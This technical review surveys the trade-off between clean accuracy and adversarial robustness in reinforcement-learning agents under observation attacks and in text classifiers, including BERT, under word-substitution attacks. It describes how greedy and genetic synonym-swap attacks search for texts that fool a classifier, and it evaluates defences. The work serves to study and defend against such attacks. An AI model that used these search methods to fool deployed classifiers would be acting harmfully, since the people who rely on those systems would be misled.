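| Stay or move at random | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The last three policies ignore their observations, so the attacker can't affect them. The other five deterministic policies stay in some states and move in others, and like the ordinary optimal policy, they earn nothing under attack. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the random one in every state under attack, whereas randomness never helps without an attacker.

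No policy is best in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 in S₂ and S₃, as "always stay" does, so it would have to stay there whatever it observed, including when the attacker showed it S₁. But then it would also stay in S₁ and earn nothing, whereas the random policy earns 50 there.

The absence of a best policy does not by itself mean that robustness reduces natural return. No policy is best when policies are compared in every state separately, but a best policy exists once the probability of starting in each state is fixed. Suppose all three states are equally likely. If the attacker always shows S₁, an agent without memory stays with some fixed probability p and earns (1 + p)/3 per step on average. This is at most 2/3, so no such agent can guarantee an average value above 66.7. "Always stay" reaches that figure with or without an attacker. The most robust policy without memory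 therefore loses a third of the natural return, and training cannot prevent this loss.

An agent with memory can avoid almost all of that loss. If it sees its rewards, it could stay until a step earns nothing, infer that it is in S₁, move once, and then stay from then on. Its values are 99, 100 and 100 whatever the attacker shows it. This policy works only because the attacker can't falsify rewards. Zhang and colleagues don't study policies that use past experience, which they leave to future work.

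### How much return an attack can take

The random policy loses nothing because its choice of action doesn't depend on what it observes. Zhang and colleagues generalise this into a bound. Total variation distance, written D_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any policy,

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

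An attack can therefore reduce return only slightly if false observations barely shift the distribution of actions. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant α is 19,802, while the most return an agent could lose is 100, so the bound rules out a total loss only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

The bound is the basis for a training method that penalises shifts in the action distribution. However, it only compares a policy under attack with the same policy without an attack, so it doesn't limit how much the penalty lowers natural return. A policy that always takes the same action incurs no penalty and may be useless. The penalty should lower natural return where an attacker can confuse states with different best actions, but not where the same action is best in all of them.

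### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the harmless case is the normal one. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their consistency assumption is that no allowed perturbation changes the optimal action:

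$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat s\in B(s)$$

Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one. An agent that follows it still acts optimally under attack, so its return is the same as it would be without an attacker. No other policy can do better under attack, because a policy combined with a fixed attacker is itself a policy, and no policy has a higher return than the optimal one. Robustness therefore need not reduce performance. Pang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for classifiers by assuming that the most probable label never changes within the perturbation set.

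This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because their example breaks the assumption. In it, the attacker can make S₁, where the agent should move, look like S₂, where it should stay. The disagreement is about how often real tasks resemble the example.

### How far the assumption holds

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. Suppose the states form a continuous range, such as every position on a line, and the attacker can shift the observation by up to ε. Any state can be reached from any other through a chain of steps smaller than ε. If the optimal action is the same at both ends of every step, it must be the same everywhere, and the agent doesn't need to observe anything. For the assumption to hold in a task that requires more than one action, states that require different actions must be more than ε apart.

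Li and colleagues accept that exceptions exist but argue that they are few. They prove that, if Q* is continuous, every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best. They estimate that the exceptional states occupy a volume of around ε^d, which is tiny when the number of dimensions, d, is large. But they prove this estimate only for a finite number of ties. In two or more dimensions, ties usually form a whole curve or surface between regions where different actions are best. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the points within ε of a single tie cover 0.03% of the area, whereas the points within ε of a straight boundary across the middle cover 2%.

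When the state space has many dimensions, the exceptional states can fill most of it. Suppose each state is a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, the size Li and colleagues use for Atari video games, and the best action depends on whether the average brightness is above one half. Random images usually have an average so close to one half that an attacker who can change each pixel by 1/255 could move about three quarters of all possible images across that boundary. Hardly any of these images would appear in a game, so the share of the space they fill is a poor measure of how much the exceptions matter.

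The return that an attack takes from an optimal agent depends on which states the agent visits and how bad its mistakes are there:

$$V^*(s_0)-\tilde V(s_0)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here the states s_t are those the agent reaches under attack, so the attacker can also steer the agent towards exceptional states. In the three-state example, staying in S₁ is worth 99 if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and moving is worth 100. Each mistake lowers the return by only 1, but the attacker causes one at every step, so the total loss is 100.

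Frequent visits to states where the best action changes don't always make mistakes there serious. An agent that balances a pole spends most of its time near the upright position, where the best push switches between left and right. Close to that switch the two pushes are almost equally good, so a mistake barely lowers the return. Misperception matters more where a small error leads to a large loss. For example, a delivery robot's quickest route might cross a narrow bridge that requires constant steering corrections. The quick route returns 100, a detour returns 90, and falling off returns 0. If the attacker can shift the robot's apparent position by more than the width of the bridge, a robust robot has to take the detour. It loses 10 in natural return even if the bridge is a millionth of the map, because the optimal robot crosses it on every trip.

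The assumption is most plausible for Atari games, where Li and colleagues set ε to 1/255, a single step of pixel brightness. It would fail only if two screens that differ by at most one step in each pixel had different optimal actions. They show frames where an attack changes a trained network's action although the optimal action appears to stay the same. Their agents also earn similar returns with and without attacks on four games. This fits the assumption but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows Q* for these games.

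The theory fits robot control less well. Joint angles, speeds and the forces a controller can apply all vary continuously. The best force usually changes slightly whenever the state does, so exact consistency fails almost everywhere, although the resulting losses may be small. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to simulated robots, but its theoretical analysis still assumes a finite set of actions. It also builds the consistency assumption into the problem's definition by allowing the attacker only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. The theorem then needs no separate consistency assumption, but it applies to real attackers only if they obey the same restriction.

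### Average and maximum error

If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, it is puzzling that agents trained to find it are so fragile. Li and colleagues blame the measure of error that training minimises. In Q-learning, a network learns an estimate Q of the values Q*, and training reduces the Bellman error, the difference between an estimate and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

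$$\Big|\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big|$$

Training normally minimises the average of this error over the states the agent visits. This average can be tiny even when the estimates are badly wrong in a few places, and an attacker can look for those places.

Li and colleagues prove this with an agent on a line from −1 to 1 that should move right when its position is positive and left when it is negative. Suppose the attacker can shift the observed position by 0.01, and the network gives the wrong action the higher estimated value in 100 narrow slivers, evenly spaced 0.02 apart and each a millionth wide. The slivers cover 0.005% of the line, so the agent almost never errs without an attacker. But every position is within 0.01 of a sliver, so the attacker can cause mistakes almost anywhere. If every estimate is within a small δ of the true value, the wrong action can have the higher estimate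 only near zero, where the two actions' true values are nearly equal. The attacker can then cause mistakes only in a strip about 0.02 wide around zero. That strip remains even with perfect estimates, so this example also violates the consistency assumption.

Training can't measure the distance to Q* directly, because Q* is unknown. But a small maximum Bellman error is enough to keep that distance small. The Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two sets of estimates by at least a factor of γ, so

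$$\max|Q-Q^*|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max\big|\text{Bellman error}\big|$$

Li and colleagues prove that no such guarantee holds in general for average error.

The argument shows that a small average error doesn't ensure robustness, but not that trained networks fail because of narrow regions of large error, or that minimising the maximum error is the only remedy. If both Q and Q* change gradually, a large error at one point implies sizeable errors nearby, which would raise the average. A penalty on abrupt changes in Q could therefore also help.

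Li and colleagues can't search every state for the largest error, so their method samples states, finds the allowed observation with the largest error for each one, and gives more weight to samples where that error is large. Their ablation tests suggest that the search matters more than the weighting. In the Atari game RoadRunner, under a PGD attack limited to 1/255 per pixel, an agent trained on plain average error scored 0. An agent trained with the search but equal weights scored 36,760, and adding the weighting raised this to 48,230.

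The method also introduces a possible cost of its own. It can't observe what would have happened if the false observation had been the true state, so it uses the training target for the real state instead. Let T be the largest error measured with this substitute, M the true maximum Bellman error, and C the most that the correct targets vary within the perturbation set, with all three weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Li and colleagues prove that

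$$|T-C|\;\le\;M\;\le\;T+C$$

Pang and colleagues' bound for classifiers has the same form. As with classifiers, training an agent constrains the network too much once T falls below C, because the network then has to give similar values to states that really differ. Li and colleagues warn that training may become unstable at this point. Natural return could then fall even in a task where the consistency assumption holds, since two states can share a best action but have different values.

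The 2025 extension applies the argument to policy-based methods, which adjust action probabilities directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. It measures error with f-divergences, a family that includes total variation and measures how much two probability distributions differ. According to Li and colleagues, ordinary policy-based training controls the average divergence over states, but robustness requires controlling the largest divergence in any state. Zhang and colleagues' bound also depends on the largest shift in any state, though in training they replace this maximum with a sum over sampled states.

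### What pruning can and cannot guarantee

Training is not the only way to make a policy less sensitive to its observations. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, study pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They combine Zhang and colleagues' bound with a limit on how fast the network's output can change:

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,c\,\tilde L_\theta\,\varepsilon$$

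Here α is the same constant as before and ε is the attacker's budget. The constant c depends on the type of policy. It is 1/4 for a policy that chooses among a finite set of actions using a softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities. L̃ is a product with one factor per layer, based on the magnitudes of that layer's weights. Pruning sets weights to zero, which can't increase any of these factors, so it can't raise the bound.

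The proof covers feedforward networks whose activation functions have limited slope. The policy must use a softmax or draw its actions from a normal distribution with fixed covariance. The guarantee applies only to pruning a fixed set of weights. Pedley and colleagues note that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and raise the bound again.

Lowering the bound L̃ doesn't guarantee a smaller loss under attack, despite the paper's title. Suppose a network computes the score for one of two actions as 5x − 5x, using two paths that cancel, and fixes the other score at zero. The scores are always equal, so the policy chooses at random regardless of what it observes, and an attack has no effect. Pruning the negative path lowers L̃ from 10 to about 7, but it makes the policy less robust, because the score becomes 5x and an attacker can now influence the choice.

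The bound is also too loose to guarantee much. For a softmax policy with γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.075, it rules out a total loss only if L̃ is below about 0.27. A network that simply outputs its input has an L̃ of 1. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and derive a sharper one, but pruning can raise the sharper bound.

They also describe how pruning might reduce natural return. Let J be a policy's average value over starting states without an attacker, and J̃ its average value under the worst attack. For an ideal policy π̄, the original policy π and the pruned policy π′,

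$$J(\bar\pi)-\tilde J(\pi')=\underbrace{J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi)}_{\text{original shortfall}}+\underbrace{J(\pi)-J(\pi')}_{\text{return lost to pruning}}+\underbrace{J(\pi')-\tilde J(\pi')}_{\text{return lost to the attack}}$$

Pedley and colleagues bound the second term by an amount that grows with the size of the removed weights, and the third by the expression that pruning can't increase. They call the result a fundamental trade-off between performance and robustness. But upper limits on two losses don't show that either must occur, and removing useless weights might not reduce performance. The trade-off is certain only in extreme cases, such as when every weight is pruned. The network then ignores its observations, so an attacker can't affect it, but it also can't perform any task that requires them.

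## Text classifiers trained against word substitutions

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give an example from film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when the attacker changed "found" to "discovered".

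### How the attack searches

If each of the N words in a text has M substitutes, the attacker can produce (M + 1)^N − 1 altered texts. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes per word. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the median review then has 10³¹ possible versions.

The attacker needs only one version that changes the label, and a greedy search often finds one quickly. The search ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it then tries the substitutes for each word and keeps the one that lowers confidence most, until the label changes. For a 200-word review with eight substitutes per word, this takes at most 1,800 queries, although there are about 10¹⁹¹ possible versions. Genetic attacks search more widely by repeatedly altering and combining a population of candidate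 texts.

Ordinary classifiers remain easy to fool. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a genetic attack lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 76.8% to 5.8% by changing about a fifth of the words.

### Certified training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of each value inside the network, so a single calculation covers all 10³¹ versions of a review, which are too many to check one by one.

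Suppose a classifier represents each word by two numbers, one for praise and one for criticism. It adds up each number over the text, and its score is total praise minus total criticism minus 1. It classifies a review as positive if the score is positive. The text is "good film", and the attacker may replace "good" with "fine" and "film" with "movie". The praise and criticism numbers are (3, 1) for "good", (2, 0) for "fine", (1, 1) for "film" and (0, 0) for "movie".

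1. For each position, find the range of each number over the permitted words. In the first position, praise is between 2 and 3 and criticism between 0 and 1. In the second, both are between 0 and 1.
2. Add the ranges. Total praise is between 2 and 4, and total criticism between 0 and 2.
3. Compute the range of the score. The lowest possible score combines the least praise with the most criticism, 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. The highest is 4 − 0 − 1 = 3.
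4. Convert the lowest score into a loss. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), a score of −1 gives 1.31.

The range includes negative scores, so the method can't certify this text. Yet all four versions score 1, and the classifier gets every one right. The bound is loose because no version has both a praise total of 2 and a criticism total of 2. For larger networks, the method repeats these steps at every layer. If an activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, the method applies it to both ends of the range.

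Training then minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss f and the upper bound on the worst-case loss, u:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{z} (1-\kappa)\,f(z,\theta)+\kappa\,u(z,\theta)$$

With κ = 0.8, the value Jia and colleagues used for IMDB, the loss in the example is 0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 1.31 = 1.11. Training can reduce this loss by moving the vectors of synonyms closer together. If "fine" moves to (2.8, 0.8) and "movie" to (0.8, 0.8), the score lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the text is certified. But the classifier can then make little use of any difference between "good" and "fine", even where that difference helps it predict the label.

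Treating all synonyms as the same word would merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those neighbours to theirs, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included both "good" and "bad". At least one permitted swap in the chain between those two words must change a positive word into a negative one. No classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on every one-word review, although the other words in a longer review may make its sentiment clear.

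### What the guarantee cost in 2019

Many of the experiments from 2019 to 2022 used small networks that large pretrained models have since largely replaced. The experiments are still useful because they directly measured how much accuracy is lost in guaranteeing robustness. The table shows Jia and colleagues' results for a convolutional network on IMDB. True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns.

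| Training | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation (four random rewrites per review) | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Certified training thus lowered clean accuracy by 8 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 67 points. Clean accuracy fell less on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a simple model that ignores word order, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, while accuracy under attack rose from 40.5% to 75.0%.

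Jia and colleagues also varied κ between 0.01 and 1 and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under the genetic attack. Giving the bound more weight lowered clean accuracy somewhat but made the models much more robust. Data augmentation never reached high robust accuracy, even with 64 rewrites per review.

Two of their choices may have lowered clean accuracy more than necessary. They trained the network to resist even substitutes that made the text implausible, which a language model filtered out at test time. They also stopped training when certified accuracy on held-out reviews was highest, without considering clean accuracy.

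The certified network's clean accuracy on its own training reviews was only 86%, lower than the standard network's accuracy on reviews it had never seen. A shortage of data would normally produce high training accuracy and lower test accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

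### Training on synonyms can raise clean accuracy

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) gave up the guarantee and trained on the altered texts themselves. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer models already trained to predict hidden words in large amounts of text. Before each round of training, they attacked the current model until the number of altered texts that fooled it equaled 20% of the training set. They then trained on the original and altered texts together.

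They compared two sources of substitutes. A2T takes a word's nearest neighbours among vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. A2T-MLM removes the word and uses a masked language model to predict which words fit the gap. The resulting sentences tend to be fluent, but a substitute can reverse the meaning, since both "good" and "bad" fit "the film was ___". The table gives clean accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the change from standard training in brackets. MR is a small set of short film reviews, and Yelp consists of business reviews.

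| Model and training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| BERT, A2T | 94.49% (+0.52) | 85.61% (+0.21) | 96.68% (+0.34) | 90.16% (−0.13) |
| BERT, A2T-MLM | 93.05% (−0.92) | 83.80% (−1.60) | 95.85% (−0.49) | 87.87% (−2.42) |
| RoBERTa, standard | 95.26% | 87.52% | 97.26% | 91.56% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 95.57% (+0.31) | 88.03% (+0.51) | 97.45% (+0.19) | 91.16% (−0.40) |
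| RoBERTa, A2T-MLM | 94.71% (−0.55) | 86.49% (−1.03) | 96.84% (−0.42) | 88.56% (−3.00) |

Training on synonym substitutions raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases, while training on substitutes from a masked language model lowered it in all eight. The gains are small. On MR, which has only 1,000 test reviews, they amount to between two and five more reviews classified correctly.

Both losses from synonym training occurred on SNLI, where masked-model substitutes also did the most harm. Changing one word in SNLI can easily change the answer. For example, "a dog runs on the beach" implies "a dog is outside" but not "a puppy is outside".

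However, A2T did not make the models very robust. On IMDB, it reduced the success rate of its own attack on BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, but TextFooler, a stronger attack that also uses synonym vectors, still succeeded 66.0% of the time, compared with 85.0% before. TextFooler's success rate fell only from 91.6% to 90.6% on MR, and it rose by two points on Yelp. These results show that training on synonyms can preserve or slightly improve accuracy, but they don't show that a model can become highly robust without losing accuracy.

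### Smoothing over random rewrites

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness without interval bounds. The classifier labels many random rewrites of a text and returns the most common answer. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates these rewrites by replacing each word with a random choice from a set of up to K related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the two words' sets overlap, which limits how much the votes can change.

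Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's set that also belongs to the set of any of its synonyms. An attacker who may change every word can shift the vote share of any label by at most

$$q_X = 1-\prod_i q_i$$

The answer is therefore safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2q_X. Suppose only two words in a text have synonyms, and the sets overlap by 95% for each. Then q_X = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and a vote of 80% to 20% is safe because the lead of 0.6 exceeds 2q_X = 0.195. With 14 such words, 2q_X is greater than 1, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. The vote shares are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

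Larger sets overlap more, but they also contain less closely related words, which garble the text. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on IMDB with a convolutional network.

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.47% | 88.48% | 88.09% | 84.83% | 67.54% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58% | 77.32% | 81.16% | 79.98% | 65.13% |

At K = 100, clean accuracy was about a point below the 89% that Jia and colleagues had reported for a standard network of the same type. Smoothing also certified slightly more reviews than interval bounds did with the same synonyms (81.16% against 79.74%). With BERT, certified accuracy was 87.35%. Clean accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy, so the drop from the undefended 91% was at most 3.7 points. Undefended BERT had 20.1% accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

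The guarantee covers only the synonyms in the defender's list. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compared defences for BERT on IMDB. SAFER had 93.5% clean accuracy but only 9.5% under TextFooler, which permits looser substitutes. The undefended model had 92.1% and 10.3%. *Text-CRS* (2023), which extends smoothing beyond substitution to other word-level changes, had 91.5% and 84.4%.

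### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud's own defence, the growth bound matrix (GBM), limits how quickly a network's outputs can change as its inputs change. It computes an upper bound on the derivative of each output with respect to each input number, and training penalises the sum of these bounds. They compared it with older methods on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PWWS, a greedy attack that replaces words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. A BiLSTM is a network that reads text word by word in both directions, and ATFL is a form of adversarial training on altered texts.

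| Training | IMDB, convolutional | IMDB, BiLSTM | Yahoo, convolutional | Yahoo, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.7% / 0.6% | 89.1% / 0.2% | 72.6% / 6.8% | 74.7% / 12.2% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% / 75.9% | 77.6% / 67.5% | 63.1% / 54.9% | 54.3% / 47.3% |
| ATFL | 85.0% / 63.6% | 85.1% / 72.2% | 72.5% / 62.5% | 73.6% / 61.7% |
| GBM | 90.2% / 76.3% | 89.6% / 76.8% | 72.8% / 66.2% | 73.0% / 67.0% |

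GBM matched or beat standard training on clean accuracy in three of the four cases and lost 1.7 points in the other. With BERT on IMDB, it left clean accuracy at 92.1% and raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 10.3% to 90.6%. If these figures are right, classifiers can be made highly robust to word substitutions with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

They are less secure than the 2019 results. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", but they report the same number in their results as accuracy under an attack called PSO, so it isn't a guarantee. All the attacks they list are general-purpose searches, and none is adaptive.

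A follow-up paper, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), adds a penalty on curvature, the rate at which those derivatives change. This time clean accuracy fell substantially in three of the four cases. On IMDB it fell from 89.7% to 79.4% for the convolutional network and from 89.1% to 88.4% for the BiLSTM. On Yahoo it fell from 72.6% to 63.3% for the convolutional network and from 74.7% to 66.4% for the BiLSTM. The convolutional comparison may exaggerate how much the penalty lowers accuracy, because the two networks may also differ in activation function. S-GBT needs a smooth one, and the standard network's figures are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which used ReLU.

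Bouri and colleagues report accuracies of 80% to 89% under PWWS, but only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying these by clean accuracy gives the accuracy on all texts, which is about 64% and 76% on IMDB, and 56% and 58% on Yahoo. The 2025 paper describes its test texts as a random sample. If its accuracies cover the whole sample, the newer defence is worse than GBM on both clean and attacked texts in all four cases.

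### Whether the substitutes preserve meaning

All these results assume that the right answer stays the same when the attacker swaps words. Hauser, Meng and colleagues tested this in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). They showed people short passages with one changed word and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, substitutes from TextFooler averaged 3.47 and those from PWWS 2.70. Substitutes from two attacks that use masked language models averaged lower, at 2.55 for BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE.

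Hauser and colleagues estimated from these ratings that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. The estimate is high partly because they count an attack as valid only if every changed word scores at least 5. About 24% of TextFooler's substitutes reached that score, so an attack that changes three words would be valid about 1.4% of the time (0.24³).

Other studies found similar faults. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that 38% of the changes made by two synonym attacks introduced grammatical errors. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that attacks using WordNet do not account for a word's sense in the sentence, and that automatic similarity checks miss many bad substitutes.

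But a change in meaning need not change the label. In one altered review from Jia and colleagues, a "creepy guy" becomes a "terrifying buddy", which is odd but leaves the review plainly negative. For *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of ordinary examples and 71% of examples chosen because a model was vulnerable to the swap. Substitutions therefore change the correct label in a sizeable minority of cases, and more often produce text that no one would naturally write.

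### The guarantee, the architecture or the meaning

Smoothing provides a guarantee while losing only about a point of accuracy on a similar network, though with a different synonym list, so a guarantee does not require losing 8 points. ATFL provides no guarantee and still lost 4 to 5 points on IMDB. The large losses in certified training seem to come from interval bounds in particular. A network trained with these bounds must be robust in a way the bounds can verify, which excludes many networks that are in fact robust, like the classifier that scored 1 on every version of "good film".

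The certified network's low training accuracy, only 86%, supports this explanation. More than 24,000 words in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues have no substitutes, so an attacker can rarely make two long reviews indistinguishable. A flexible enough network could in principle memorise the label of nearly every training review and still predict it after any permitted substitution. The certified network's failure to do so suggests a limit in the bounds or the optimisation, rather than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness to these substitutions.

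Architecture affects how much clean accuracy is lost, largely by changing how loose the bounds are. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, interval training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 8.0 points on IMDB and 9.5 on Yahoo. It lowered the accuracy of the BiLSTM, which passes information through many more steps, by 11.5 and 20.4 points. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, note that the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, which makes them unsuitable for transformers such as BERT. They therefore use interval bounds only in a shallow first stage and apply smoothing after it. The choice of word vectors also affects how loose the bounds are. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports that using vectors with synonyms already close together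 raised verified accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

ASCC, which trains against the whole region of vectors between a word and its synonyms, lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by 4.9 points for the convolutional network and 4.3 points for BERT, so pretraining alone does not prevent the loss.

Changed meaning best explains the difference in accuracy between Yoo and Qi's two methods, which use the same models, data and search but take their substitutes from different sources. The human ratings support this explanation, since masked-model substitutes scored lowest. But the masked-model attack was also stronger, succeeding against standard BERT on 76.6% of IMDB reviews compared with 42.9% for the synonym attack, so some of the loss may come from training on harder examples. Changed meaning is a weaker explanation for the 8 points of accuracy that Jia and colleagues lost, because they took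 their substitutes from the same kind of synonym vectors that Yoo and Qi used without loss. However, Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word at once, so small shifts in meaning could add up.

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from ignoring useful cues that an attacker can alter. Zhao and colleagues give the example of professional critics, who may use more jargon and also write harsher reviews. Jargon then helps predict a negative label, but an attacker can add it to a favourable review without changing the verdict. A classifier that ignores jargon is harder to fool but slightly less accurate. Retraining with only substitutes that human readers had approved would help separate this loss from the loss caused by substitutions that change the meaning, provided the attack stayed equally strong.

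## Text classifiers trained with perturbed word vectors

Training on perturbed word vectors avoids the slow search through synonyms, because the algorithm can follow gradients as it would with images. Most experiments with this method have found small gains in clean accuracy.

### How the training works

The steps below describe PGD-AT, the version that Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues tested in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022).

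1. Convert each word in the text to its vector, and call the whole list of vectors X.
2. Choose a small random perturbation δ, with one number for each number in X.
3. Run PGD on δ, as for images: move it a short way in the direction that raises the loss on X + δ, and shrink it back to length ε if it exceeds that budget. Altinisik and colleagues used three rounds.
4. Add the loss on X to the loss on X + δ, and adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the sum.

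With μ and τ for the step sizes, f for the classifier and Π for the shrinking in step 3, the two updates are

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\delta+\mu\nabla_\delta L(f(X+\delta),y)\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\nabla_\theta\big[L(f(X),y)+L(f(X+\delta),y)\big]$$

The earlier classifier scores "good film" as total praise minus total criticism minus 1, which gives a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31. With a budget of 0.2, the worst perturbation lowers each word's praise number by 0.1 and raises its criticism number by 0.1. The score falls to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.44, so training minimizes the sum of the two losses, 0.75. Replacing "film" with "movie" would move that word's vector from (1, 1) to (0, 0), a distance of 1.41, which is seven times the budget, so the training does not cover this synonym.

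A common variant penalises any change in the classifier's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. It replaces the label y in the perturbed loss with the classifier's own output on the clean text, so it also works on unlabelled text. Altinisik and colleagues call their version LDS, for local distribution smoothness.

Both methods take far less time than A2T, the synonym-based training of Yoo and Qi. On IMDB, Altinisik and colleagues needed 79 minutes for ordinary training, 158 for PGD-AT, 163 for LDS and 1,600 for A2T.

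### Gains in clean accuracy from 2016 to 2020

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied adversarial training to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They used an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, and perturbed its word vectors with a single gradient step of the maximum allowed size. The network could have learned word vectors so long that the perturbation no longer mattered, so they rescaled the vectors to a fixed average size.

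On IMDB, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. The smoothness variant, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped less, giving 7.20% with labelled reviews alone and 6.78% with the unlabelled ones added. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient when there are many dimensions. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by a vector of 256 numbers, which makes about 61,000 dimensions, so a random change typically alters the loss by only about 1/250 as much as a change of the same length along the gradient.

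Adversarial training also changed which word vectors lay close together. After ordinary training, "good" was the fourth-nearest neighbour of "bad", because the two words appear in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was the 36th. A small change to a vector must not reverse the classifier's verdict on a film, so words that suggest opposite verdicts have to lie further apart.

On MR, a set of short film reviews, standard adversarial training lowered the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but the smoothness variant raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the training signal from fewer than 10,000 labelled ones. They proposed the method only as a regulariser, a technique to prevent overfitting, and not as a defence, since an attacker presumably can't reach the vectors inside a model.

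Later work applied the idea to pretrained transformers. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several gradient steps per text to make the perturbation harder for the classifier. With almost no extra computation, each step also gives the gradient for improving the classifier's weights. Ordinary PGD training discards this weight gradient at every step except the last. FreeLB averages it over all the steps and then updates the weights once, so the classifier learns from several perturbed versions of each text.

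Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) used the smoothness penalty in *SMART* and added a second penalty that stops the classifier's predictions from changing too much from one update to the next. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced ALUM in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applying the smoothness penalty during pretraining, when the model learns to predict hidden words. They preferred this penalty to a loss based on the right answer because many hidden words have several acceptable replacements.

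The table gives performance on clean inputs. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks. Two of them, MNLI and RTE, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE has 2,500.

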